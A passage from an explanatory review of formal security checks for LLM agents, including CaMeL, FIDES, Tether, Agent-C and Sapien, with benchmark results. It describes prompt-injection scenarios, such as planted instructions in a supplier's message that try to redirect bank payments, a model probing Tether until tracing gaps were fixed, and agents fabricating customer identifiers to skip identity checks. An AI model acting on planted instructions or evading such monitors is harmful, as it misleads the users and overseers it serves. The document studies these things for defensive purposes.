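This is sound, but after its first message the agent can't pay anyone, even payees in the bank's own records. The survey *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026) lists such over-tainting as a problem that designers try to reduce, for example by replacing data with variables. In 2023, Simon Willison proposed dividing the work between two models, only one of which reads untrusted text. Two designs from 2025, CaMeL and FIDES, combine this idea with labels.

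### CaMeL writes the plan first

In Google DeepMind's CaMeL, a privileged model reads the user's request and writes a plan as a short program in restricted Python. A quarantined model reads untrusted content and returns a value, but has no tools. As Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026) explain in *CaMeLoT*, an interpreter runs the plan and records every value's sources and permitted readers. Before each tool call, a policy function checks these records.

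Suppose an employee asks the agent to pay the $3,000 invoice in Smith's latest message. The privileged model might write:

```
message = read_message("Smith")
payee = query_ai_assistant(
    f"Find the account number in: {message}", AccountNumber)
transfer(payee, 3000)
```

Smith's message may contain a planted instruction to email his bank statements to a stranger. Even if the quarantined model follows the instruction, it can only return an account number, and the plan contains no call that sends email. The attacker can still choose the account number, but the interpreter has recorded that `payee` derives from the message, so a policy for rule D denies the transfer. The policy would allow the transfer if the plan had looked up Smith in the bank's payee records, using the name from the employee's request, and the bank had marked those records as trusted.

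CaMeL thus prevents untrusted text from adding a tool call to the plan. The text can still alter values and, if the plan contains an `if`, influence which branch runs. This protection depends on a correct interpreter, correct source records and a trustworthy request from the user. The case for it is an argument from the design, not a machine-checked proof. Nikolaou and colleagues note that CaMeL's developers listed the lack of formal treatment as a limitation.

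The separation also carries over to systems with several agents. In an example from *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), a database agent and the agent that coordinates it both receive an injected instruction through tool outputs. Both treat the instruction as untrusted data, so it doesn't affect what they do next.

### FIDES hides only what would taint the context

CaMeL's planning model can't revise its plan after seeing a tool's result. FIDES, which Costa and colleagues developed at Microsoft, lets the model plan step by step:

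1. A tool returns a result in which each field has its own label.
2. If a field would raise the label of the model's context, FIDES stores it in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. The model sees the other fields as usual.
3. The model can pass the variable to another tool. The argument keeps its own label, while the decision to call the tool keeps the label of the context.
4. The model can also ask a quarantined model a question about the variable. The answer goes into a new variable.
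5. If the model needs to see the content, it can inspect the variable, but its context then takes on the variable's label.

FIDES can also limit how much information an answer carries. Suppose a customer writes, "Please pay my landlord again." If the agent searches the bank's records for a name taken from the message, the result is untrusted, because its label includes the label of the search term. The agent can instead have the quarantined model choose one of the customer's eight saved payees. FIDES adds the type "one of eight" to the label, and the bank can write a policy that accepts untrusted choices of this type, as a deliberate exception to rule D. A planted instruction could then make the agent pay the wrong saved payee, but not a new account.

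With suitable labels and policies, FIDES enforces explicit secrecy for confidential data and blocks important calls made in an untrusted context. Costa and colleagues assume that the tools and the planner behave correctly. In their formal model, the language model is deterministic, so it always gives the same output for the same input.

### The cost in completed tasks

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES with GPT-4o on AgentDojo, the prompt injection benchmark. After correcting the benchmark's scoring by hand, they counted 152 successful attacks against an ordinary agent and none against FIDES with its policies switched on. The zero covers only attacks that broke a policy, and the corrections removed some cases in which the attacker got a harmless message sent or altered the wording of an answer. The tested policies didn't check tool arguments, so they were weaker than rule D.

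The table shows the share of tasks each agent completed when there was no attack:

| Area | No policy | Labels and policy, nothing hidden | FIDES with policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

Hiding data lets the agent complete some of the tasks it would otherwise fail under the policies, except in travel, where the policies block little and the model struggles to use variables. A stronger model helps, and with OpenAI's o1, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks. Many banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it. FIDES blocks these tasks by design, because labels alone can't show whether an instruction in an untrusted file is legitimate or planted.

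Reports differ on how much CaMeL reduces task performance. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that it stops nearly all AgentDojo attacks with comparable task performance. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) reports a loss of up to 30% from defences such as CaMeL and FIDES. When Nikolaou and colleagues ran CaMeL on 97 harmless tasks with Claude Haiku 4.5, it completed 49, including 6 of 16 in banking. They didn't run an undefended agent for comparison, and 22 of the tasks failed both in CaMeL and in their own extension because the plan didn't do what the user wanted. The run therefore doesn't show how many tasks failed because of CaMeL's security measures.

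Kolluri and colleagues, who also work mostly at Microsoft, argue that such comparisons are unfair because the defended agent must work alone, while the undefended one would in practice need a person to approve its important actions. They propose measuring the share of tasks an agent completes with at most k human interventions. Their agent, Prudentia, extends FIDES by giving the model the labels and policies that apply, so that it can account for them when planning. On AgentDojo, it completed up to 9% more tasks than FIDES without human help and needed up to 1.9 times fewer interventions overall.

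Prudentia can also ask a person to endorse untrusted data, which changes its label to T. If a supplier's email lists ten invoices, an employee can endorse the email once instead of approving ten payments. But one mistaken endorsement releases all ten payments, and in Hossain and colleagues' study people often approved requests they should have refused. The measurements of Prudentia assume that a person would approve every call that needs approval in a successful run, so they include how often the agent asks but don't test whether people decide correctly.

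### From runtime labels to proofs

CaMeL discovers a violation only when the plan reaches the forbidden call, by which time it may already have sent emails or changed records. CaMeLoT, the extension by Nikolaou and colleagues, checks the plan before any tool runs. It turns the program into a finite graph of states, marks which variables derive from untrusted data, and passes the graph to the model checker nuXmv. Its version of rule D is:

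AG ( call_send_money → ¬(recipient_tainted ∨ amount_tainted) )

For the plan that takes the payee from Smith's message, nuXmv returns a path that ends in the transfer. CaMeLoT describes the path to the planning model, which can then rewrite the plan to use the payee records. The graph allows any number of passes through a loop, so the checker may reject a safe plan, but it won't miss a violation because of a loop. Some facts, such as who can read a shared file, aren't known in advance. CaMeLoT could fully reproduce 22 of CaMeL's 28 security policies for AgentDojo and leaves the others for CaMeL to enforce at run time.

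CaMeLoT can also check the order of tool calls. Nikolaou and colleagues wrote seven rules for an agent that handles security alerts, and one unsafe plan for each rule. CaMeLoT caught all seven plans and a simplified CaMeL caught one, but the researchers had designed the rules to go beyond what CaMeL can express. One rule requires human approval before the agent disconnects a computer. Its formula tests only whether the plan has called the tool that requests approval. The plan the researchers label as safe disconnects the computer without checking whether approval was granted. The bank's workflow avoided this mistake with a separate `approved` step.

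*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) proves a much stronger theorem. It defines a small programming language in which calling a language model is an operation, and proves in Lean that every agent written in it satisfies noninterference. To do so, it also tracks the labels of data that determ本 which step runs next, whereas explicit secrecy ignores them. In the brochure example, the decision to contact the mailing company would therefore be secret too.

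Many useful tasks require releasing some information derived from secrets, so a system needs a way to decide when that is safe. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) uses a separate model call, which compares the proposed output with the protected records and answers "safe" or "blocked". The proof establishes that every outgoing write passes through this check. It does not establish that the check answers correctly, which was tested in experiments that found very low leakage. SPA raises a similar concern about systems with a separate policy for each tool, where the guarantee depends on every policy being correct and complete.

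### Tether infers what a shell command does

CaMeL and FIDES need to know what each tool reads and writes. If an agent can run shell commands, a single call may start a script that opens dozens of files and contacts a server. Tether, developed mainly at Google DeepMind and Google, finds out what a command does by running it in isolation:

1. It runs the command in a disposable layer on top of the file system. The command sees the real files, but its changes go into the layer. A proxy holds every outgoing network request.
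2. A component called Isolate records the command's system calls, which are its requests to the operating system to open, read or write files and to use the network. From these it infers a sequence of abstract actions, of which there are eleven kinds, such as "read", "copy" and "upload".
3. A monitor written in Lean checks each action against the policy and updates its record of the system's state.
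4. If the policy allows every action, Tether applies the changes to the real file system. Otherwise it discards them. The proxy forwards or drops each held request according to the policy's decision on the actions so far.

The state has three parts: the context taint, which is the label of everything the agent has read; the agent's privilege, either user or administrator; and a map σ that gives the label of each file and network address. The main updates are:

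| Abstract action | Update |
|---|---|
| read(r) | taint becomes taint ⊔ σ(r) |
| write(r) | σ(r) becomes σ(r) ⊔ taint |
| copy(a, b) | σ(b) becomes σ(a), joined with the label of b's folder |
| upload(r, host) | no change |
| escalate(p) | privilege becomes p |

System calls don't show exactly which bytes went where, so Isolate is conservative. If a script reads one file and then writes another, Isolate counts that as a flow from the first to the second, even if their contents have nothing in common.

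### The report that becomes sensitive

The main example in *Tether* involves two files, a public status report and a sensitive inventory of a company's servers. The agent may upload the report to an outside site, but not the inventory. The policy allows an upload only if σ(file) ⊑ Public.

| Step | Abstract action | Report's label before | Decision | Report's label after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | upload(report, site) | Public | Allow | Public |
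| 2 | copy(inventory, report) | Public | Allow | Sensitive |
| 3 | upload(report, site) | Sensitive | Deny | Sensitive |

Steps 1 and 3 use the same shell command, so a check that reads only the command can't distinguish them. If the agent copies the inventory to a temporary file and from there to the report, each copy keeps the label and the policy still denies the upload. Dogwood, which keeps a log of events instead of labels, needs a separate pattern for each number of intermediate copies. Tether still lets the agent upload another report that it copied from a public template.

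The copy in step 2 doesn't show the inventory to the agent, so the context taint stays low. If the agent prints the inventory on its screen, the taint rises to Sensitive. The full policy used in the experiments joins the taint with the file's label before it allows an upload. Once the taint is Sensitive, the agent can't upload even a public file to an outside site, because none of Tether's actions lowers the taint.

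### What the Lean proofs cover

The researchers proved four properties of the policy engine, which hold for any lattice of labels:

- If a rule denies an action, adding more rules to the same policy can't reverse the denial.
- If a policy requires a second policy, nothing in the first can permit an action that the second denies.
- The order in which an author writes the rules doesn't affect the decision.
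- A denied action leaves the recorded state unchanged.

These theorems, like those about Cedar's engine, don't show that a particular policy is good. However, the prototype runs the Lean code directly, so it doesn't need the tests AWS uses to check that Cedar's Rust program matches its Lean model.

To check a policy Π, its author describes a bad state and asks whether any sequence of allowed actions leads there from the starting state S₀:

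∀ actions: ¬bad( exec_Π(S₀, actions) )

The language model that drafts the proof can also look for a sequence that reaches the bad state. It may fail at both, in which case we still don't know whether the bad state can be reached.

The policy for the experiments has 24 rules and four confidentiality levels: Public, Internal, Sensitive and Secret. One of its theorems states that the context taint never rises above Sensitive. The core of the argument is an induction on the number of actions:

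1. At the start, the taint is at most Sensitive. The theorem assumes this.
2. Suppose it is still at most Sensitive after some number of actions. Only reading a resource or receiving data from the network can raise it, and the policy allows either only if the data's label is at most Sensitive.
3. The join of two labels that are both at most Sensitive is also at most Sensitive. The claim therefore still holds after the next action.

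The theorem also establishes that data labelled Secret at the start never reaches the agent's context. Proving this also requires showing that every copy of the data keeps its label. Six further theorems cover actions such as sending sensitive data to outside hosts, changing protected system files, and gaining administrator rights after reading untrusted data.

These results address an earlier problem, in which the bank's agent could read the payment service's key from a file and bypass the gateway. If the bank labels the file Secret, the policy stops the agent from reading the key and stops a script from sending it beyond the local network.

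The theorems are about abstract actions, so they apply to the real machine only if Isolate infers those actions correctly. *Tether* includes Isolate in its trusted base, along with the operating system's kernel, the system-call tracer, the disposable file layer, the network proxy, and Lean's proof checker, compiler and runtime. The starting labels also have to be right, because Tether will allow the inventory to be uploaded if nobody marks it as sensitive.

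To test Isolate, the researchers generated random chains of file operations, carried out each operation by a randomly chosen method, and compared the decisions and labels with the correct ones. They also had a language model try to get past Tether in ten tasks. The model's success rate fell from 40% to 0% over three versions as the researchers fixed gaps in the tracing, including one involving hard links, which give the same file a second name. The proofs about the engine and the policy couldn't have revealed these gaps. A second model discarded any attempt that used mechanisms outside Tether's scope, so the 0% applies only to attacks within that scope.

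### The evaluation on recorded runs

The researchers replayed recorded runs from two benchmarks for coding agents, MonitoringBenchHonest for system administration and LinuxArena for software with several connected services. In some runs the agent does only its assigned task, while in others it also pursues a harmful goal. The researchers used the same rules for every task but set each task's labels and permitted hosts from its description. For comparison, they tested Auto Mode, the component of Claude Code in which a language model reviews each command, with and without the text of Tether's policy.

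| Benchmark | Monitor | Harmful runs blocked | Harmless runs blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| MonitoringBenchHonest | Tether | 199 of 199 | 5 of 218 (2.3%) |
| | Auto Mode | 173 of 199 | 77 of 218 (35.3%) |
| | Auto Mode with policy | 164 of 199 | 32 of 218 (14.7%) |
| LinuxArena | Tether | 145 of 145 | 69 of 1,372 (5.0%) |
| | Auto Mode | 142 of 145 | 78 of 1,372 (5.7%) |
| | Auto Mode with policy | 143 of 145 | 23 of 1,372 (1.7%) |

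Of Tether's 74 false alarms, 50 came from unrequested changes to protected files, and 7 from contact with hosts that the task description didn't mention. The other 17 came from reads of secret or sensitive files, for example when a search command opened every file in a folder. Isolate can't detect whether the agent used what the command read.

Tether's perfect score applies only to runs whose actions it can model, and this restriction also gives it an advantage over Auto Mode. The researchers excluded runs that they couldn't replay in full, that used outside services they couldn't imitate, or that involved background processes or database operations. They also excluded runs in which the harm lies in the meaning of the content, such as a malicious change to code that the agent is allowed to edit.

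*Tether* doesn't report how many runs this removed, only percentages, and it doesn't state clearly what they are percentages of. 28.2% of runs in MonitoringBenchHonest and 22.1% in LinuxArena would have required judging the content, which no formal monitor can do. A stricter policy that stops all background processes and database access would intercept a further 36.3% and 71.5%, respectively. The paper doesn't report how many harmless runs that policy would interrupt.

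The researchers also refined the policy using benchmark runs and report no separate test set, so both the perfect score and the false alarm rate may be worse on new tasks. Even a 5% false alarm rate could be a burden. If one run in a thousand were an attack, Tether would interrupt about fifty harmless runs for each attack it stopped.

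## Experiments with a formal checker in the agent's loop

Tether was tested on recorded runs, so no agent had to respond to a denied call. In live use, an agent may respond by asking for the missing approval, repeating the call, giving up or looking for another way to finish its task. Several teams have therefore put a checker between a running agent and its tools, and measured how often the agent breaks a rule and how often it completes its task.

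### Counting tasks that are both safe and correct

A checker can block every forbidden call and still be useless to customers if the agent then completes nothing. Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026), in *The Verifier Tax*, combine the two concerns in the safe success rate (SSR), the share of all tasks that an agent completes correctly without breaking a rule. For n tasks:

SSR = (1/n) · Σ successᵢ · (1 − violationᵢ)

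Here successᵢ is 1 if task i ends with the right result, and violationᵢ is 1 if the agent breaks at least one rule during the task. Otherwise each is 0. The unsafe success rate is the share of tasks that the agent completes correctly while breaking a rule.

To take made-up numbers, suppose the bank gives its agent 100 payment tasks. Without a checker the agent completes 60, but in 40 of these it skips the approval that rule C requires. The bank then adds a gateway that blocks every unapproved transfer. The effect on the SSR depends on what the agent does in those 40 tasks:

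| | Safe successes | Unsafe successes | Failures | SSR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No gateway | 20 | 40 | 40 | 20% |
| Gateway, agent then gets approval in 2 of the 40 | 22 | 0 | 78 | 22% |
| Gateway, agent then gets approval in 30 of the 40 | 50 | 0 | 50 | 50% |

The gateway blocks 100% of the forbidden transfers in both lower rows, so readers can't use that figure to distinguish a useful system from a nearly useless one.

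### How Agent-C checks a call

Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, built a checker named Agent-C that intervenes while the model is still producing a call. Developers write rules in a small language whose main forms are "before", "after", "for all", "exists" and "sequence". Rule C would look roughly like this:

```
before(
  transfer(payee=p), True,
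  a:ask_approval(payee=q),
  p == q && output(a) == "yes"
)
```

Agent-C translates it into first-order logic, with t and t′ as positions in the trajectory:

∀t ( tool(t) = transfer → ∃t′ ( t′ < t ∧ tool(t′) = ask_approval ∧ payee(t′) = payee(t) ∧ output(t′) = "yes" ) )

Suppose the agent has checked a balance and obtained approval for Smith, and the model now starts to write a transfer to Jones:

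1. Agent-C states the history as facts. Position 0 is the balance check, and position 1 is the approval for Smith.
2. The model generates the tool's name and then its arguments. Agent-C checks that each argument has the right type.
3. Once the call is complete, Agent-C adds it to the facts as position 2.
4. The SMT solver Z3 looks for a complete run that begins with these three events and obeys every rule. It finds none, because the transfer at position 2 needs an earlier approval for Jones and the events at positions 0 and 1 are already fixed.
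5. Agent-C discards the call, returns to the point before the tool's name, and lets the model generate again with a penalty on the version it rejected. The model might now produce a request for Jones's approval, which Z3 accepts.
6. If the model uses up its retries, Agent-C records an error message that the model can read at its next step.

Step 5 requires the model's probabilities for each next token (a word or part of a word). Commercial providers don't give full access to these, so for their models Agent-C discards the whole output and sends the prompt again.

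In step 4 the solver looks for an acceptable continuation, so Agent-C can also handle rules about later events. If the bank requires a log entry after each transfer, Agent-C allows the transfer because the entry can still follow. If the model then tries to finish without writing the entry, Z3 finds that ending there would break the rule, and Agent-C ends the run with an error status.

The language has no time windows and can't add up amounts over the history, so it can't express rule B directly. But a rule can read a tool's stored data through functions that the tool's developer supplies, and the bank could supply one that returns the past hour's total. Kamath and colleagues assume that no other process changes these data in the meantime. Two agents that share one hourly limit would violate that assumption.

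### What 100% conformance means

The soundness theorem concerns a single step. Write τ ⊢ Ψ if the trajectory τ has some continuation that satisfies the rules Ψ. If τ ⊢ Ψ and Agent-C returns the call c, then:

(τ followed by c) ⊢ Ψ

The proof follows the program's structure. Only one branch returns a call that the model wrote, and the program reaches it only after the solver has found a continuation. The error message in step 6 has no effect on any tool, and no rule refers to it. A second theorem, proved by induction from this result, states that every run that ends normally has obeyed the rules throughout.

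Kamath and colleagues define conformance as the share of tasks in which the agent follows the policy, and Agent-C scores 100% in every experiment. Given the theorem, a lower score would have indicated a bug in the program or a gap between the rules and the measurement. The 100% is therefore good evidence about the implementation, but not a finding about how agents behave. If a developer mistranslated the written policy and the measurement used the same translation, the score would still be 100%.

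Some rules require the customer's explicit consent. Kamath and colleagues added a tool, `action_confirmed`, that only records this consent in the trajectory. The description suggests that the model decides when to call it. If so, a model that wrongly believes the customer has agreed can record consent and satisfy the formula. At the bank, an employee's answer is the output of a separate tool, so the model can't supply it.

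### Agent-C on τ-bench

The more informative measure is what Kamath and colleagues call utility, the share of tasks that the agent completes while following the policy. This is the safe success rate under another name. They measured it on τ-bench, a benchmark in which an agent serves a simulated customer under a written company policy. It has 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks, and they added 17 hostile tasks in each area, in which the customer wants something that the policy forbids. On the ordinary tasks, Agent-C had these effects:

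| Model and area | Conformance alone | Conformance with Agent-C | Utility alone | Utility with Agent-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, retail | 91.9% | 100% | 71.0% | 73.6% |
| GPT-5, airline | 71.3% | 100% | 38.0% | 42.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, retail | 93.0% | 100% | 76.5% | 80.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, airline | 70.0% | 100% | 42.0% | 43.5% |

In the paper's summary figures, conformance rose from 83.7% to 100% for GPT-5 and from 77.4% to 100% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. These averages include the hostile tasks, on which the unprotected models did much worse. Claude followed the policy in only 4 of the 17 hostile retail tasks and carried out the harmful request in 5.

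The paper also reports that overall utility rose from 66.1% to 70.6% for GPT-5 and from 71.8% to 75.2% for Claude. These figures don't match the table's results by area. Averaging those results, weighted by the number of ordinary tasks, gives a rise from 61.0% to 64.3% for GPT-5 and from 66.1% to 69.3% for Claude. Either way, the gain is between three and five percentage points.

In the airline tasks, enforcing the policy with Agent-C stopped Claude's violations but rarely helped it succeed. Without Agent-C, Claude broke the policy in 15 of 50 tasks. With it, Claude never broke the policy, but the number of tasks it completed safely rose by less than one on average, so it still failed nearly all of those 15.

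Smaller models gained far more. Utility for Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model, rose from 11.3% to 42.1% in retail and from 12.0% to 39.3% in airline. When Kamath and colleagues made Agent-C resend the prompt to this model instead of backing up within the output, utility was 36.5% in retail and 36.7% in airline. Backing up also roughly halved the number of tokens the model had to write. With the larger Qwen3-32B, ordinary tasks took an average of 480 seconds under Agent-C and 333 seconds without any guard.

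### When agents don't recover from a block

Sah and colleagues also used τ-bench, but their result was much more discouraging. They ran 2,970 conversations with two open-weight models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B, in three designs. In the first, the model calls tools directly. In the second, the same model serves as a planner, an actor that writes the calls and a verifier that reviews them. The third design also gives the verifier the company's rules. If the verifier rejects a call, the actor reads the criticism and tries again.

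The third design intercepted up to 94% of forbidden actions, but the safe success rate stayed below 5% in most settings. Of the tasks in which at least one action was blocked, GPT-OSS-20B completed 21% of the simpler ones and almost none of the complex retail ones. It broke a rule in some of the tasks it completed. The extra planning and checking multiplied the number of tokens by 2.0 to 2.8, an increase that Sah and colleagues call the verifier tax.

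In the agents that completed the most tasks, the main violation was inventing a customer's identifier instead of obtaining it from the customer or a tool. This let an agent skip the identity check and still reach the correct final state.

The paper's abstract presents the 94% as a share of forbidden actions, but the introduction presents it as a share of conversations in which the verifier intercepted something. The second claim is weaker, because a verifier can stop one forbidden call in a conversation and miss the next. After three rejected attempts in one turn, the system also let the last proposal through so that the conversation could continue, which a bank's gateway would never do. An audit program counted any resulting violations afterwards, so this didn't inflate the safe success rate.

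### Why the two results differ

Both teams used the retail and airline tasks of τ-bench, so the tasks themselves explain little. Most other parts of the experiments differed:

| | Agent-C | *The Verifier Tax* |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Qwen3 (8B, 14B and 32B) | GPT-OSS-20B, GLM-4-9B |
| Simulated customer | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Qwen2.5-7B |
| Checker | SMT solver with formal rules | The agent's own model with written rules |
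| After repeated rejections | Error message, no forbidden call | Last proposal goes through |
| Turn limit | Not a focus of the study | 15 for GPT-OSS-20B, 30 for GLM-4-9B |

Dantas and colleagues attribute Agent-C's rise in utility to regenerating rejected calls instead of only blocking them. But the actor in Sah and colleagues' system also gets up to three attempts and a written criticism, so the systems differ in how they use retries. Agent-C penalizes the rejected version, and its solver gives the same verdict every time. A model that reviews its own calls may misread a rule in both roles, or reject a valid call. Backing up within the output can explain only a small part of the gap, since Qwen3-8B achieved over 36% in both areas even when Agent-C only resent the prompt.

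The strength of the agent's model doesn't explain the gap on its own either, since Qwen3-8B is smaller than both of Sah and colleagues' models. The simulated customers may matter more. A weak model playing the customer can leave out a detail or fail to confirm a purchase, and a limit of 15 turns gives the agent few chances to ask again.

The definition of a violation may matter most. Sah and colleagues count a run as unsafe if the agent uses an identifier that it didn't get from the recorded data. In Kamath and colleagues' retail example, the rule requires a successful customer lookup that matches the order's owner, but it doesn't check whether the customer supplied the email address used in the lookup. A run could satisfy this rule and fail Sah and colleagues' stricter audit, so the same trajectories could produce quite different safe success rates.

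Nobody appears to have applied Sah and colleagues' audit to Agent-C's trajectories, or run Agent-C on GPT-OSS-20B with their simulated customer. Either experiment would help separate these explanations. Until then, the results support a narrower conclusion than either headline, namely that exact enforcement can raise the safe success rate when the rules are complete and the agent can find a permitted route. A high share of blocked actions doesn't show that enforcement has raised that rate.

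### AgentLTL: one set of rules for scoring, blocking and training

In *AgentLTL*, Elkoussy and Perez (2026) kept the rules fixed and varied the response to a violation. They wrote the rules in a version of temporal logic with variables, for instance "every search is eventually followed by a citation", and used them in three ways.

The first use is to score finished runs. Each rule has a weight, and the compliance score is 1 minus the broken rules' share of the total weight. If the bank gives rule C a weight of 2 and rules A, B and D a weight of 1 each, a run that breaks only rule C scores 1 − 2/5 = 0.6. The score is useful for comparing agents, but an average of 0.9 doesn't mean that 90% of runs are safe.

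The second use is to check each call before it runs. Elkoussy and Perez compared two responses to a violation with a baseline without intervention. "Block-and-warn" stops a violating call and explains why, but lets the agent make the identical call if it tries again. "Soft-block" ends the run after three violations of the same rule. Seven models worked through 12 kinds of procedure at five levels of difficulty, and correct solutions took 2 to 50 calls. The tools did simple arithmetic under names such as `tool_a`, so that a model couldn't answer from general knowledge.

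| Model | Correct answers, baseline | Compliance, baseline | Compliance, block-and-warn | Compliance, soft-block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B | 32.5% | 0.617 | 0.717 | 0.623 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 50.8% | 0.789 | 0.961 | 0.877 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 43.3% | 0.874 | 0.829 | 0.799 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 55.6% | 0.596 | 0.867 | 0.530 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 98.9% | 0.909 | 0.896 | 0.937 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 94.4% | 0.735 | 0.823 | 0.739 |
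| Kimi-K2.6 | 82.8% | 0.831 | 0.891 | 0.724 |

Block-and-warn helped five of the seven models, while soft-block gave the worst result for three. (The paper's text gives the number as four, but its results table shows three.) Stopping a run early can lower its score, because the run can then no longer satisfy rules that require something to happen later. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the scores under the two responses differ by 0.337, although the rules are identical. This suggests that the model could often correct itself if given the chance.

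In the baseline, DeepSeek-V4-Pro usually reached the right number but often took steps in the wrong order. Qwen3-Next-80B followed the procedure more closely but got most answers wrong.

In a separate test, Elkoussy and Perez asked three models to locate functions in 16 code repositories, and required every name, file path and number in an answer to appear in some tool's output. Under the normal prompt, Qwen3.5-397B answered correctly in about half the runs, but none of these correct answers satisfied the rule. The model seems to have answered partly from memory. With a stricter prompt, more answers satisfied the rule, mostly because the model refused more questions, and a refusal satisfies the rule because it names nothing.

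The third use is training. Elkoussy and Perez trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, by reinforcement learning, in which the model tries a task many times and a reward makes the better attempts more likely. Half the reward was for compliance, and the rest was for answering correctly and for similarity to a reference solution. On types of procedure left out of training, accuracy rose from 7.7% to 46.2% and compliance from 0.628 to 0.803. On the full benchmark, accuracy rose from 13.4% to 57.2%, while the average number of tool calls fell from 50.5 to 9.1.

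The improvement can't be attributed to the rules alone, because the reward also included the answer and the model solution. The trained model still broke rules, averaging 0.775 compliance on the full benchmark. Training with a formal score makes violations less likely, so a gateway would have fewer calls to block, but the gateway is still needed.

### Sapien's policy for each task

The systems described so far enforce rules that someone wrote for a whole application. An assistant with access to email, files and payments gets more varied requests, and a transfer that is right for one request may be theft under another. *Sapien*, from researchers mainly at Google, describes an engine that creates a new policy for each request. A language model writes the policy from the user's request and the tools' documentation before the agent reads anything else, so text planted in an email can't influence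 the policy.

The policy is a regular expression, a pattern that describes permitted sequences. Suppose an employee asks the agent to move the whole balance of Smith's current account to Smith's savings account. The policy might be:

```
read_balance(account="Smith current")@b .
transfer(payee="Smith savings", amount=PREDICATE(equals_balance))
```

The dot means "followed by", and `@b` stores the result of the first call. `equals_balance` is a short Python function that compares the proposed amount with the stored balance. The agent can't choose another payee, make a second transfer or transfer money before it has read the balance. Other operators allow alternatives, repetition and tasks whose steps can interleave.

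Some requests, such as "do the tasks on my to-do list", depend on information the agent has yet to fetch. The policy then contains a placeholder, and Sapien generates the missing part once the agent has fetched the list. For conditions that code can't test, such as whether an email faithfully summarizes a document, a policy can include a yes-or-no question for another model to answer.

Most security tests plant an instruction and count how often the agent obeys it, which mixes the strength of the policy with the model's own resistance. The *Sapien* researchers assume instead that the attacker already controls the agent. They also assume that every yes-or-no question gets the answer the attacker wants, and that a placeholder filled from text under the attacker's control permits everything. For each pair of a user's task and an attacker's goal, they ask whether the policy admits any sequence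 of calls that achieves the goal:

1. If the attack needs a tool that the policy never permits, the policy rules it out.
2. If the policy permits the benchmark's own recorded attack, the attack succeeds.
3. Otherwise, a language model searches for a permitted attack. If it finds one, the attack succeeds.
4. The researchers judge the remaining cases by hand.

This isn't a proof, because the model and the researchers can both overlook an attack in steps 3 and 4. The policies can contain arbitrary Python, so no algorithm could settle the question for all of them.

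On the 949 pairs from AgentDojo, the policies ruled out 93–95% of attacks, depending on the model that wrote them. A simple list of permitted tools for each task ruled out 83–87%. For Toolathlon, a benchmark of longer tasks, the researchers designed attacks that mostly use the tools the task itself needs. Sapien ruled out 62–85% of 40 of these attacks across four models, compared with 22–35% for the lists. On the full set of 212 attacks, which the researchers ran with only one model, Sapien ruled out 65% and the lists ruled out 32%.

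More than 80% of the attacks that remained possible depended on the meaning of text. For example, a policy for a report-writing task has to let the agent write a report, and an attacker who controls the agent can fill the report with false statements. Other attacks remained possible because the policy was looser than necessary. One generated policy misspelled a parameter's name and so left the real parameter unrestricted.

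Agents completed almost as many tasks with the policies as without them. On AgentDojo, they completed one to five fewer of 97 tasks, and on Toolathlon their success rate stayed within 4% of the unrestricted agent's. The policies had a larger effect on speed, because a model has to write each one. An average Toolathlon task took 679 seconds instead of 548.

The researchers also recorded what agents did after a denial. On Toolathlon, agents resolved 84% of the blocked actions within one retry. Denials were rare on AgentDojo, but agents followed only 17 of the 54 with a permitted call, and 11 of the 20 affected tasks failed. Toolathlon's longer tasks could usually be completed another way, whereas a block on AgentDojo often applied to the one change the user had asked for.

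### AgentSpec and ProbGuard

AgentSpec uses simpler rules, each with a trigger, a condition and a response. The bank could write rule A's limit as "on a transfer, if the amount exceeds $5,000, reject". Dantas and colleagues report that AgentSpec prevented over 90% of unsafe executions by coding agents, eliminated all hazardous actions in tests with agents acting in physical settings, and achieved full compliance in tests of automated driving, while adding milliseconds of running time per rule.

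AgentSpec did less well as a comparison system in Kamath and colleagues' experiments. With Qwen3-32B on the ordinary tasks, its conformance was 84.1% in retail and 79.3% in airline. For example, it failed to enforce the restrictions on cancelling flights. Kamath and colleagues wrote the AgentSpec rules themselves, and AgentSpec's developers might have written better ones. Agent-C's perfect conformance didn't always mean that it completed more tasks safely. Its utility was higher than AgentSpec's in retail (53.3% against 37.4%) but lower in airline (35.8% against 38.7%).

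ProbGuard is designed to warn before a violation becomes imminent. It uses recorded runs to build a Markov chain, a set of situations with a probability for each move from one to the next. Suppose that after reading a message with payment details, the bank's agent asks for approval 70% of the time and transfers the money immediately 30% of the time. The agent then has at least a 30% chance of breaking Rule C, so a monitor with a 20% threshold would raise the alarm as soon as the agent reads such a message.

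According to Dantas and colleagues, ProbGuard warned of violations in automated driving up to 15.84 seconds ahead, without false alarms, and reduced unsafe behaviour by household agents by 65.37%. Its guarantee is statistical and concerns the estimated probabilities. These may no longer apply if the bank switches to a new model or an attacker creates situations that are absent from the recorded runs.

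### How certain the evidence is

Dantas and colleagues graded the evidence from 38 studies, dated 2022 to 2026, for nine principal claims in the field. They used GRADE, a four-level scale from medicine. Seven claims received the lowest rating, Very Low, which means further studies would probably produce substantially different figures. The other two received Moderate, the second-highest rating.

Each of the seven findings rests on one or two studies in a narrow area. The benchmarks differ so much that results are hard to combine, and the field has no randomized evaluations. Most studies test agents in fixed or isolated environments, and some of the tasks may have been in the models' training data. The verifier tax finding comes from a single study, and Dantas and colleagues call for independent replication.

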